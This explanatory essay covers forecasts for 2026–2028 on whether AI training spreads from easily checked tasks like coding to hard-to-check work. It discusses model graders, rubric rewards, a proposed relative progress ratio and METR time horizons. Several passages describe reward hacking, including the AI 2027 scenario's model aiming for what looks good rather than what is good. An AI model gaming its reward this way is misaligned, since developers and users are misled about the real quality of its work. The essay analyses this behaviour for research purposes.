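# Forecasts for 2026–2028 that test whether AI training can spread to hard-to-check tasks

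## The two views and what each one predicts

Developers train large language models in two main stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of mostly human text. During post-training, developers shape how the model uses what it has learned. Since OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, much of post-training has been reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a scorer marks the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

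Much therefore depends on the scorer. Code comes with tests, and a formal proof comes with a proof checker. Models have improved very fast on these easily checked tasks, where a program can readily mark the result right or wrong. No such program exists for hard-to-check tasks such as writing a legal memo, a treatment plan or a research proposal. Only expert judgment, or real-world results that take time to appear, can establish whether that work was good.

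People who follow the field disagree about whether training will keep improving AI performance on hard-to-check tasks. On the widening view, language models become good enough to replace expert judges, and one hard-to-check task after another becomes trainable, meaning that developers have a reward signal good enough for more training to yield real improvement. On the stall view, gains on these tasks flatten at the point where the models' judgments stop matching expert opinion. Much of the interest in this question arises because forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI systems will take over AI research, a good part of which is hard to check.

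### Why training favours tasks a program can check

In a November 2025 post that Willison (2025) reproduced, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy wrote that the best predictor of which jobs a neural network will do well is verifiability, or roughly how far an AI can practise the job. Practice needs an environment that is resettable, so that a new attempt can start from the same place; efficient, so that the AI can make a great many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each attempt.

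Fixing a bug has all three properties, because a fresh copy of the code loads in seconds, thousands of copies can run side by side, and the tests pass or fail. Writing a grant proposal has perhaps one. The model can always write another draft, but a panel needs weeks to read it, and years may pass before anyone knows whether the research deserved the money. In the longer version of the post, which MarketNews carried, Karpathy added that models can learn such tasks only by generalizing from other training or by imitating human examples, so these tasks lag.

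Helen Toner argues in the 2025 essay *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that if a person has to mark every attempt, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay for and wait for. The harder the task, the fewer people can mark it. With automatic marking, the main limit is computing power, which large developers can buy. Toner also distinguishes being easy to verify from having a definite answer. Whether a certain reaction will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but someone has to run the experiment to get it. A poem written to a list of formal constraints has no single right answer, but it is easy to check whether it meets them.

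A checker helps after training as well as during it, because a model that has one can make many attempts and keep the best. Toner's example is OpenAI's o3, which reached 88% on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, after 1,024 attempts at each problem. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ranks tasks on this basis. Software tasks that the model can check for itself come first, since it can write a test suite and keep fixing whatever fails. Tasks that a developer can check during training, but that the model cannot easily check on the job, come second, and harder-to-check tasks come last. The post's author suspects that the gap between the first two groups is much larger than the gap between the last two. That is one researcher's impression from running models on large projects. If it is right, it is awkward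 for the widening view, because a good training reward for legal memos would improve them only a little, and the larger gain would need a judge that the model could also consult while it worked.

### Graders, rubrics and transfer

When a task has no checker, the obvious substitute is a model grader, a language model that scores another model's output either to evaluate it or to supply the training reward. According to Toner, a grader can assess almost anything, but there is no guarantee that its scores reflect what the developer cares about. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may differ by type of task.

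A bare request for a mark out of ten leaves the grader a lot of latitude, so developers can break quality down into a checklist. For a rubric reward, someone writes a list of criteria and gives each a weight, the grader marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share:

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) ÷ (total weight of all criteria)

Suppose a rubric for a memo on a contract dispute gives 5 points for naming the governing statute, 3 for the correct limitation period, 3 for the strongest opposing precedent and 1 for staying under two pages. A memo that does everything except mention the precedent earns 9 out of 12, or 0.75, and training then favours whatever produced that score. The memo would lose no points for an invented case citation or a muddled argument unless the rubric's writer had thought to list them. This problem, in which the reward goes up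 but the quality it stands for does not, is called reward hacking.

The case for graders relies on the fact that judging work is often easier than doing it. Toner cannot design a good logo but can tell a professional one from an amateur one, and managers routinely assess work they could not have produced. But how much easier judging is depends on the task. For a research proposal, judging whether the idea is good may take most of the effort needed to come up with it.

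Toner's essay also separates two questions that the rest of the dispute depends on. One is where else, beyond mathematics and coding, developers can grade answers automatically. The other is how far gains in the graded areas transfer to everything else. Transfer means that training on one kind of task improves performance on another. Toner had some evidence for it. Researchers had found that extra code in pretraining helped models with logical problems that involved no code, and the habits of noticing a mistake, backtracking and splitting a problem into parts look useful nearly everywhere. Toner guessed that developers would find automatic grading for a few more areas, which make up a small share of what people want from AI, and that transfer would then be strong enough for hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples to suffice for each of many other areas.

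### The widening view in its own words

The most explicit dated version is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published in April 2025. In March 2027, a fictional company gets large returns from iterated distillation and amplification. The company uses far more computing power on each of a model's answers, by letting it think longer or by running many copies and keeping the best results. It then trains a new model to reach the same quality with less computing power, and repeats the cycle. Keeping the best results requires a way to judge them, so early versions of the method worked mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easier to check. *AI 2027* describes models by March 2027 as "sufficiently good at verifying more subjective things", such as the quality of a piece of work, and the method starts to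 improve them at many tasks.

Two details of the scenario point the other way. Research taste, the ability to choose what to study and which experiments to run, is still hard to train at that date because feedback is slow and data are scarce. A month later, the new model is very good at producing impressive results, but it aims for what looks good to the company, which is not always what is good. The scenario presents this as an alignment problem, but it is also reward hacking, the mechanism the stall view relies on, and it occurs alongside very fast progress.

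The March 2027 date in *AI 2027* is looser than its claim that graders will learn to judge subjective work. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team tried to give its most likely guess on the big points, then filled in many details it knew were individually unlikely. Notes added to *AI 2027* explain that 2027 was the team's single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, with medians somewhat later. The claim about graders is close to the centre of the story's mechanism, so it is fair to hold the team to it.

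Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made the broadest claim on this side in June 2026. In its *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark call a stall in progress unlikely. They write that every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". Two of their measurements bear directly on hard-to-check tasks. One is the success rate on the most open-ended tasks that staff gave to Claude's coding agent, which reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. For the other, Claude models read 129 real research sessions up to the point where the researcher took a wrong turn, and each proposed a next step. The best model's proposal beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

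Another copy of Claude did the judging in both series, and if model graders are drifting away from expert opinion, curves like these would keep rising anyway. Anthropic checked the judge in the second series. At 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time, so it does not simply favour models. The check cannot show whether the judge agrees with experts on difficult cases. An "open-ended" task can also be easy to check. In Favaro and Clark's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting. Nobody had specified the problem, but anyone could confirm the fix by running the jobs again.

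### The stall view in its own words

The philosopher Toby Ord stated the stall view in June 2026, saying that hard-to-check tasks follow a different curve from easily checked ones, with a lower plateau. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) makes a weaker claim, that there is a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. If Ord is right, expert ratings of hard-to-check work will eventually stop rising. Under the weaker claim, they could keep rising, but more slowly than coding performance.

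Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026), a study that Kapoor and Narayanan ran with a larger team. The team gave frontier agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results. The agents did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both of the agents' papers. This grading is closer to expert judgment than anything in Anthropic's series. But the study covers two papers, and the graders knew that a machine had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. Because it is a single measurement, it can show a chasm but not whether the chasm is growing.

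In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, their AI as Normal Technology essay on the study, Kapoor and Narayanan call the findings tentative. They expect quick progress wherever there are verifiable signals, and leave open how soon better training might remove the failures. Narayanan, commenting elsewhere on Anthropic's data, allows that developers might get past these limits in the near future, and neither he nor Kapoor has predicted a plateau.

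Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, offers a different kind of support by comparing extrapolated time horizons with figures OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. However, messy work and hard-to-check work overlap only in part; for example, a tangled codebase can still have tests.

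A third position lies between the two camps and may be closer to the truth than either. The Redwood Research post holds that taste and judgment are improving, but substantially more slowly than the general ability to carry out long tasks. It tentatively suggests that taste does not transfer well between domains, so outside the heavily trained ones it improves mostly through pretraining, which advances perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If that is right, hard-to-check work would improve steadily at a third to a half of the overall pace, which would give each camp some support.

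### What each view predicts

Neither camp has published a test that would distinguish the two views, so the following predictions are inferences from what members of each camp have written. They compare rubric scores with expert-rated quality, meaning quality as judged by qualified people who do not know whether a human or a model produced the work.

If the widening view is right, training on rubric rewards raises both the rubric score and the expert rating, and in fields where developers have built graders, the expert rating rises about as fast as coding performance. If the stall view is right, the rubric score keeps rising while the expert rating flattens. Both views predict a rising rubric score, so it is not evidence for either. Under the stall view, a developer who notices that the grader has drifted may also stop training on it, and then both the rubric score and the expert rating flatten.

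Transfer complicates the widening signature much more. If physicians rate a model's medical advice more highly each year, medical rubrics may have worked, or the model may have become a better reasoner through training on code and mathematics and applied that skill to medicine. Toner could not tell, for example, whether OpenAI had built its web research tool, Deep Research, by finding a way to grade research tasks at scale or had needed only a little specialised training on top of a model that already reasoned well. OpenAI knows which it was, but outsiders mostly have to infer it from fields where nobody has built graders.

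| If this explains progress | Rubric scores in a field with graders | Expert ratings in that field | Expert ratings in a field without graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widening | Rise | Rise at about coding's pace | Lag well behind |
| Stall | Rise | Flatten | Flatten |
| Transfer alone | Rise | Rise | Rise too |

The last column is the hardest to interpret, since a field may lag because graders fail there or because no company has chosen to work on it. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* reports a talk in which Karpathy said that users are "slightly at the mercy" of whatever the laboratories put into the training mix, and gave the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as an example. On Dubach's reading, Karpathy expects everything to become automatable eventually, with verifiability mainly determining the order. That puts him closer to the widening view in the long run, even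 though the stall view relies on his three conditions.

Transfer would still count against the stall view's forecast, because expert ratings would not flatten, but it would not show that graders work. This matters for later progress, since gains from transfer should last only as long as coding keeps improving and spilling over, while gains from graders depend on the graders.

### Which forecasts can be scored, and when

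Few people on either side have made forecasts with dates and numbers for hard-to-check work. Most of the existing numbers are about coding. The Redwood Research author expected that by the end of 2026 models would succeed half the time at easily checked software tasks that would take a person years to decades and need few new ideas. That deadline is this month. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI 2027 team, moved the team's dates slightly earlier, based partly on surveys in which Anthropic staff estimated their coding speed-up at 1.25 times and, seven months later, at 4 times.

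The two camps come closest to a shared, dated forecast in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), an essay that members of both groups wrote together. According to an abstract of the essay, existing benchmarks will probably saturate by 2028, and AI systems will still fail at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. Both camps could agree to these forecasts because they don't address the disagreement between them. A system can fail at some routine tasks and still be improving at legal memos as fast as at code.

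Forecasts for 2026 can be scored now. New ones need a date, and two useful dates are 31 December 2027 and 31 December 2028. The first is nine months after graders master subjective work in the AI 2027 scenario, and the second allows for delay. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the forecast pace. At that pace, the 23 months between the scenario's publication and March 2027 would become about 35, and the milestone would arrive in spring 2028. This estimate is crude, because progress in the scenario speeds up and real progress may well have been faster in 2026 than in 2025. But it suggests that if the widening view is correct but its timeline is too early, the effect should still be visible in expert ratings by the end of 2028.

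## How to write a forecast that tells the two views apart

A forecast question is useful in this dispute only if the two camps would bet differently on it. A clear date, source and answer are not enough. For example, a question might ask, "Will the best model score higher on a legal-memo rubric at the end of 2027 than it does today?" Both camps would say yes with something like 95% confidence, so the answer would change nobody's mind.

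### How far one answer should move a reader

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the move. In terms of odds it is a single multiplication:

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the answer if one view is right, divided by its probability if the other view is right. When the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the answer does not change the odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the general principle that two hypotheses differ in empirical content only if some possible observation is more likely under one than under the other.

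Suppose a forecast has a 75% chance of resolving yes if the widening view is right and a 25% chance if the stall view is right. A yes then has a likelihood ratio of 75 ÷ 25 = 3, so a reader who started at even odds would end at 3 to 1, or 75% confidence in widening. A no would lower the same reader's confidence to 25%. A reader who started at 10% would reach only 25% after a yes.

The 75% and the 25% are rough estimates, but the calculation also works with ranges. If the chance of a yes is between 60% and 85% on the widening view, and between 15% and 40% on the stall view, the ratio is between 1.5 and 5.7. A reader who started at even odds would then, after a yes, put the probability that the widening view is right between 60% and 85%.

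A question with a large ratio can still be a poor test if the answer that gives that ratio is unlikely. "Will experts prefer the model's memo in every single comparison?" might have a 3% chance of a yes on the widening view and a 0.1% chance on the stall view. The ratio for a yes is 30, but a yes is very unlikely on either view, and a no would barely change anyone's mind. Value of information accounts for this by weighting each possible change of mind by the chance that it happens. For a reader at even odds, who has one bit of uncertainty, the 75-against-25 question removes 0.19 bits on average, and the 3-against-0.1 question removes 0.012, about a fifteenth as much.

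Writing questions that score well on this measure is hard. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, had eight models propose sub-questions for 293 prediction-market questions, then measured how far the market price moved when each sub-question was answered. Even frontier models only narrowly beat a baseline with random timing. People given more time have done better. For *Conditional Trees*, a study of extinction risk from AI, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and forecasters, turned their answers into 75 questions, and adjusted thresholds wherever a yes or a no looked too certain. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, which favor milestones that are easy to specify. The factor of nine is rough because it relies on ratings from only eight forecasters.

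Even good questions may narrow the disagreement only a little. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about extinction risk spent eight weeks looking for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring their views closer. One of the best they found was expected to close about 5% of the gap. Their dispute was about 2100, while the one between widening and stall is about the next two years, so questions here should close more of the gap, though how much more is a guess.

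### Why five answers are worth less than five

If one view gives each of five questions a 75% chance of a yes and the other gives 25%, each yes multiplies the odds in favor of the first view by 3. Five yeses would move a reader from even odds to 243 to 1, or 99.6% confidence, provided the answers are independent. Here that means someone who knew which view was right would learn nothing about one answer from another.

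In an example from Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, someone at an airport is guessing whether Andrew or Betty has come to collect them. Andrew is twice as likely to drive the blue car, Betty is four times as likely to honk, and Betty is twice as likely to be there already. Each driver's choice of car plausibly has no bearing on whether they honk, so these ratios can be multiplied, and a blue car that is waiting and honking gives odds of 4 to 1 for Betty.

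Results in writing, medical advice and research proposals will not be independent, because the same few models will take every test. One unusually good model would raise all the results together, and so would a shared flaw in the judging, such as experts favoring polished prose. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, leaves open why scores rise together across fields. Developers may be buying training data for each field separately, or there may be an underlying general ability. If it is general ability, results in five fields provide little more evidence than a result in one.

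Even a small chance of a common cause removes most of the benefit of asking several questions. Suppose there is one chance in ten that a single cause settles all five answers alike, and that otherwise they are independent. The probability of five yeses is then 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.75⁵ = 0.289 on the widening view and 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25⁵ = 0.026 on the stall view, a ratio of 11. If the chance of a common cause is one in two, the ratio drops to 4, barely more than the 3 that a single question gives.

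Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute had the same problem and did not know how strongly their own questions were correlated. One way to find out is to collect conditional forecasts. In a "conditional pair" on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores probability forecasts, forecasters estimate the chance of one outcome if a second happens and if it does not. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) series pairs four of the Institute's indicators with extinction risk in this way. The useful pair here would condition the medical advice question on the professional writing question, with separate forecasts from people in each camp.

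### No ruler fits every field

Testing the stall view means comparing the rate of progress on hard-to-check tasks with the rate on coding. In August 2026 Gregory Lewis argued that AI capability has no good y-axis, meaning no scale on which one more unit always stands for the same amount of improvement. Unlike degrees Celsius, test scores don't have that property. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in mathematics is probably better at it than someone who gets 4, but nobody would call them 50% better.

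Lewis argues that a score is evidence about whatever the test measures, which is in turn evidence about the thing people care about. A higher score usually still suggests a better model, but the gap between two scores reflects the size of the real difference only if both links are nearly exact, and in AI neither is. Lewis's most striking example is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. It was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If minutes are the right unit, that one upgrade was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same data show steady progress.

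Anyone could therefore make progress in writing appear to stall by plotting coding in minutes and writing in percentage points. Lewis recommends arguing about specific measures in their own units instead of capability in general, with money as perhaps the least bad. That is good advice for most purposes, but testing whether one field is falling behind another requires a common unit.

Lewis's essay points to the odds of winning a game as a true ratio scale, an observation Lewis credits to Toby Ord, the philosopher who also stated the stall view. Doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of beating any given opponent. Lewis objects that winning is not the same as ability, but this matters less here because expert-rated quality already depends on which piece of work experts prefer.

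### The relative progress ratio

The common unit is therefore the log-odds of a win or tie in a blind comparison with a professional's work. If *p* is the win-or-tie rate,

log-odds = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

relative progress ratio = gain in log-odds on the hard-to-check task ÷ gain in log-odds on coding

Both gains compare the same earlier model with the same later model. Suppose coding goes from 50% to 80%. Its log-odds go from 0 to ln 4, a gain of 1.39. If professional writing goes from 50% to 60%, its gain is 0.41, and the ratio of the writing gain to the coding gain is 0.29. If writing reaches 75%, its gain is 1.10 and the ratio is 0.79.

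Percentage points are simpler than log-odds, but they mislead near the top of the scale. If coding goes from 80% to 95% while writing goes from 50% to 65%, both gain 15 points, but coding has cut its losses by three quarters and writing by less than a third. In log-odds, writing's gain is only 0.40 times coding's. The choice of scale can therefore change the result, and Lewis's argument applies to log-odds too. Tasks in one field may also separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than tasks in another, which would inflate the gain there. Using one benchmark with one grading procedure for every field reduces the problem, and OpenAI's GDPval does this with tasks from 44 occupations.

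A ratio of 0.75 or more will count as favouring the widening view, 0.4 or less as favouring the stall view, and anything in between as inconclusive. These cut-offs are judgement calls and don't come from a published source. The upper one allows hard-to-check work to lag coding a little, as most people on the widening side would expect. The lower one can't distinguish a plateau from slow growth, because the Redwood Research author's estimate of progress at a third to a half of the overall pace would also put the ratio at or near 0.4. Telling them apart takes two readings, one for 2027 and one for 2028. On a plateau, the second would be close to zero.

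The ratio can also mislead when coding scores are near their ceiling. If coding rises from 94% to 95% while writing rises from 60% to 75%, the ratio is 3.6, but only because coding had almost no room to improve. Forecasters should therefore compute the ratio only if coding has gained at least 0.5 in log-odds, the equivalent of going from 50% to 62%. If the coding tasks have become too easy to allow that gain, the comparison needs harder ones.

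Disagreement among graders also pulls measured win rates toward 50%. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), expert graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. If each grader independently picks the better piece with the same fixed probability, that level of agreement implies a probability of about 82%. Even a model that was always better would then win only 82% of comparisons. Suppose coding and writing both truly go from 50% to 80%, but tests mark the code without error while experts mark the writing. The writing would appear to reach only 69%, and the ratio would be 0.59 instead of 1. If experts mark both, the distortion nearly cancels, and the worked ratios of 0.29 and 0.79 become 0.32 and 0.82. So the coding half of the ratio needs expert judges too, even though code has tests.

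### How many comparisons, and who makes them

Telling a win-or-tie rate of 55% from one of 50% takes about 780 independent comparisons. The calculation allows a 5% risk of a false alarm (hence the 1.96) and demands an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power (hence the 0.84):

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 780

Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 190 comparisons, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 4,900. A ratio combines four win-or-tie rates, so it is noisier than any of them. With 780 comparisons behind each rate, a true ratio of 0.79 would usually produce an estimate between 0.6 and 1.0, and a true ratio of 0.29 an estimate between 0.14 and 0.44, which is enough to distinguish the two. With 220 comparisons behind each rate, the estimate for a true ratio of 0.79 could fall anywhere from 0.4 to 1.2.

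Independence is the hardest requirement to meet. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three outputs per model for each of 220 tasks and had three people grade each output, for a total of 1,980 gradings per model. But the nine gradings of each task share that task's quirks. If they correlate at 0.3, the 1,980 gradings carry about as much information as 580 independent ones. Adding tasks would therefore help far more than adding graders per task.

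The obstacle to expert grading is its cost. A GDPval expert took 109 minutes on average to make one comparison, which cost about $86 at median wages, so 780 comparisons cost roughly $67,000 for each model in each field. Model graders cost far less, so many published win-or-tie rates rely on them. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value of AI work per unit of energy, used a small Gemini model as judge and compared it with human experts on 32 cases. They agreed on 23, but with so few cases, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. A win-or-tie rate from a model judge therefore cannot resolve a question about expert-rated quality, because the two camps disagree about whether such judges track experts.

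The qualifications of GDPval's experts are a reasonable minimum for the human judges. Those experts had at least four years of experience in the occupation, with an average of 14, and passed an interview, a background check and a quiz. The judges also should not work for the developer of any model in the comparison or grade tasks they wrote.

Removing model names may not blind graders, because writing style can reveal the source. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the names from the files but left the writing alone, and they concede that experts may have guessed the source. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. *WorkFactory* (2026), a paper on training agents for office work, instructs its model judge never to infer identity from style, but this instruction does not remove the stylistic clues. A better check is to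 have each grader guess, after choosing, which piece a machine produced. If most guess correctly, the study should report separately the win-or-tie rate among those who guessed wrong. The order of the two pieces should also vary, so that any preference for the first cancels out.

Length and layout need similar care. GPT-5's win rate rose by five points, with no change to the model, when OpenAI's researchers told it to check its own formatting and improved the software around it. Five points is also the smallest difference that 780 comparisons can detect. Both pieces should therefore go to the grader in the same template and under the same word limit, and the study should publish their lengths.

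Ties can also shift the win-or-tie rate. If two equally good professionals tie 10% of the time, each wins 45% and has a win-or-tie rate of 55%, so 50% is slightly below parity. A hurried grader may call more ties and raise the rate. Studies should report wins, ties and losses separately, and the forecast is resolved by the win-or-tie rate.

The earlier model is the best publicly available coding model on the opening date, the later model is the best on the closing date, and both take the tests in every field. Choosing the top scorer separately in each field would reward luck. Unreleased models do not count, because outsiders cannot repeat the test. The model's setting can also affect its score. On the *All evaluations* page of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, Claude Opus 5.5 is rated 1866 at the "max" setting and 1836 one setting lower on version 2.1 of the firm's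 GDPval-based ranking. A 30-point gap on that scale means winning about 54% of the time, though the margin of error on each rating is almost as large as the gap. A question should name the benchmark version and require both models to use the highest public setting and the same scaffold, meaning the tools and instructions around the model. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), results that Epoch AI collects from outside sources generally do not hold the scaffold constant.

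### The question template

Loose wording has made simpler forecasts than these hard to settle. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet that by the end of 2021 a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for less than $100. When the date came, the two sides needed an arbiter to decide what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant. The terms "expert" and "as good as" could cause the same problem in the forecasts that follow.

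Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the psychologist Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who saw the future could say definitely whether its criteria had been met. "Will AI write well?" fails this test. Every forecast that follows uses the same fields, and an invented question about school lesson plans shows how to fill them in.

| Field | What it fixes | Example |
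|---|---|---|
| Question | One measured outcome and a threshold | Will the relative progress ratio for lesson plans be 0.75 or higher? |
| Opening date | The day after which the wording stays the same | 15 January 2027 |
| Closing date | The last day to forecast, and for a model to come out | 31 December 2027 |
| Source | A named study or ranking, its version, and a publication deadline | A named blind comparison with teachers as graders, published by 31 March 2028 |
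| Fallback | What replaces the source if its publisher withdraws it or models saturate it | Any study with at least 780 independent blind comparisons per model and field |
| Voiding | When nobody's forecast counts | No qualifying study by the deadline, or a coding gain under 0.5 |
| Widening view | Probability of a yes | 65%, inferred |
| Stall view | Probability of a yes | 15%, inferred |

The question has to resolve from a published source. Metaculus rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, so no platform will run 780 comparisons to answer one. For unusually important questions, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a person or small group that decides the answer. A council could rule on whether a study meets the conditions above, but someone would still have to run the study.

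The fallback matters because benchmarks do not last. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* gives the example of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that appeared at the end of 2023 and was saturated about two years later. A benchmark used for a question that opens now and closes on 31 December 2028 has to stay usable for about as long. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* asks writers to say whether they care about the source or the truth behind it. Here it is the truth, so a substitute study will do. If models reach the ceiling on coding, the ratio no longer has a usable denominator and the question needs harder coding tasks. But if models start to win nearly every blind comparison in a hard-to-check field, that is strong evidence for the widening view and not a reason to void the question.

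Voiding questions can bias the results. Metaculus resolves a question as ambiguous when the facts stay unclear, for instance because a source has vanished, and annuls it when the facts are clear but one of its assumptions has failed. It scores neither. Suppose that expert ratings are equally likely to rise or stay flat, and that developers publish every rise but only half of the flat results. Two-thirds of the scored questions would then show a rise, because questions about unpublished results would be voided. An independent source avoids this bias where one exists. Where a developer is the only source, the final tally should list every voided question with the reason.

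In the last two rows, "inferred" means that the probability is based on what people in that camp have written about related matters, not on a forecast by a named person. Where a named person gave the number, the name and date are listed with it. The distinction affects how much an answer should count. If the two camps put the probability of a yes at 65% and 15%, a yes has a likelihood ratio of 4.3. If the inference overstates the gap and the true figures are 55% and 30%, the ratio is 1.8, and a reader who started at even odds should end at 65% instead of 81%.

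## Coding: the yardstick for the other forecasts

Coding progress is the denominator of the relative progress ratio, so any forecast about writing, medicine or research proposals needs a reliable measure of it. The best-known measure is the time horizon, published since March 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### How METR computes a time horizon

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the calculation starts with over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a success criterion that a program can check. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable time. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and reviewers look through suspicious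 runs for reward hacking. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve assumes that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount, β, each time the task gets twice as long:

log-odds of success = β × log₂(horizon ÷ task length)

When the task is exactly as long as the horizon, the log-odds are zero, so the agent succeeds half the time. If the horizon is four hours and β is 0.6, the agent succeeds on 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour tasks, and its horizon at 80% success is about 48 minutes.

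The horizon measures task difficulty by how long people take, and agents usually finish the same tasks several times faster. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

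The people who set the times are new to each task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the codebase would be faster, which matters a lot when comparing METR's hours with hours inside a company.

### How fast the easily checked side is moving

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, and METR (2026) got the same figure after enlarging its task suite and re-estimating the recent models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months across two task suites. The horizon grows tenfold in a year at that pace, compared with a little more than threefold at the old one.

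Other evidence points the same way. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics, all mainly about programming and mathematics, and warned that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. Both views predict this pattern, so none of this evidence favours one over the other.

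The trend is much more reliable than any single estimate. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over twenty. For Opus 4.6, which METR put at about 12 hours, it ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its older task suite gives unreliable estimates above 16 hours. The November update therefore added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage.

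One forecaster has already run into this ceiling. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best horizon at the end of the year. By early March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought this was much too conservative because Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours. A forecast of 24 hours is above the range where the suite it was based on gives reliable results, so the suite could show that Cotra had been too cautious, but not by how much.

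*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the variation between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data don't show whether stronger people took the harder tasks. If they did, the chart understates how long the longest tasks are and how fast the frontier has progressed.

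Time horizons would make a poor denominator even if they were measured perfectly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AIs. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relative progress ratio avoids this problem because it counts wins and ties instead of hours.

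### Redwood's forecast for very large tasks

Some software tasks suit AI better than METR's suite does. The Redwood Research author forecasts a 50% horizon of years to decades at the end of 2026 for tasks that a model can check for itself and where a bad early decision rarely ruins the result. The author put that horizon at between a month and several years on 1 March, roughly 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, and had previously expected it to be only about 4 times as long.

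Part of the evidence came from the author's own experiments. Agents worked almost unaided on two projects that would each take 3 to 30 person-years, and seemed to complete 3 to 12 months of useful work. One project nearly matched a closed-source product in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features.

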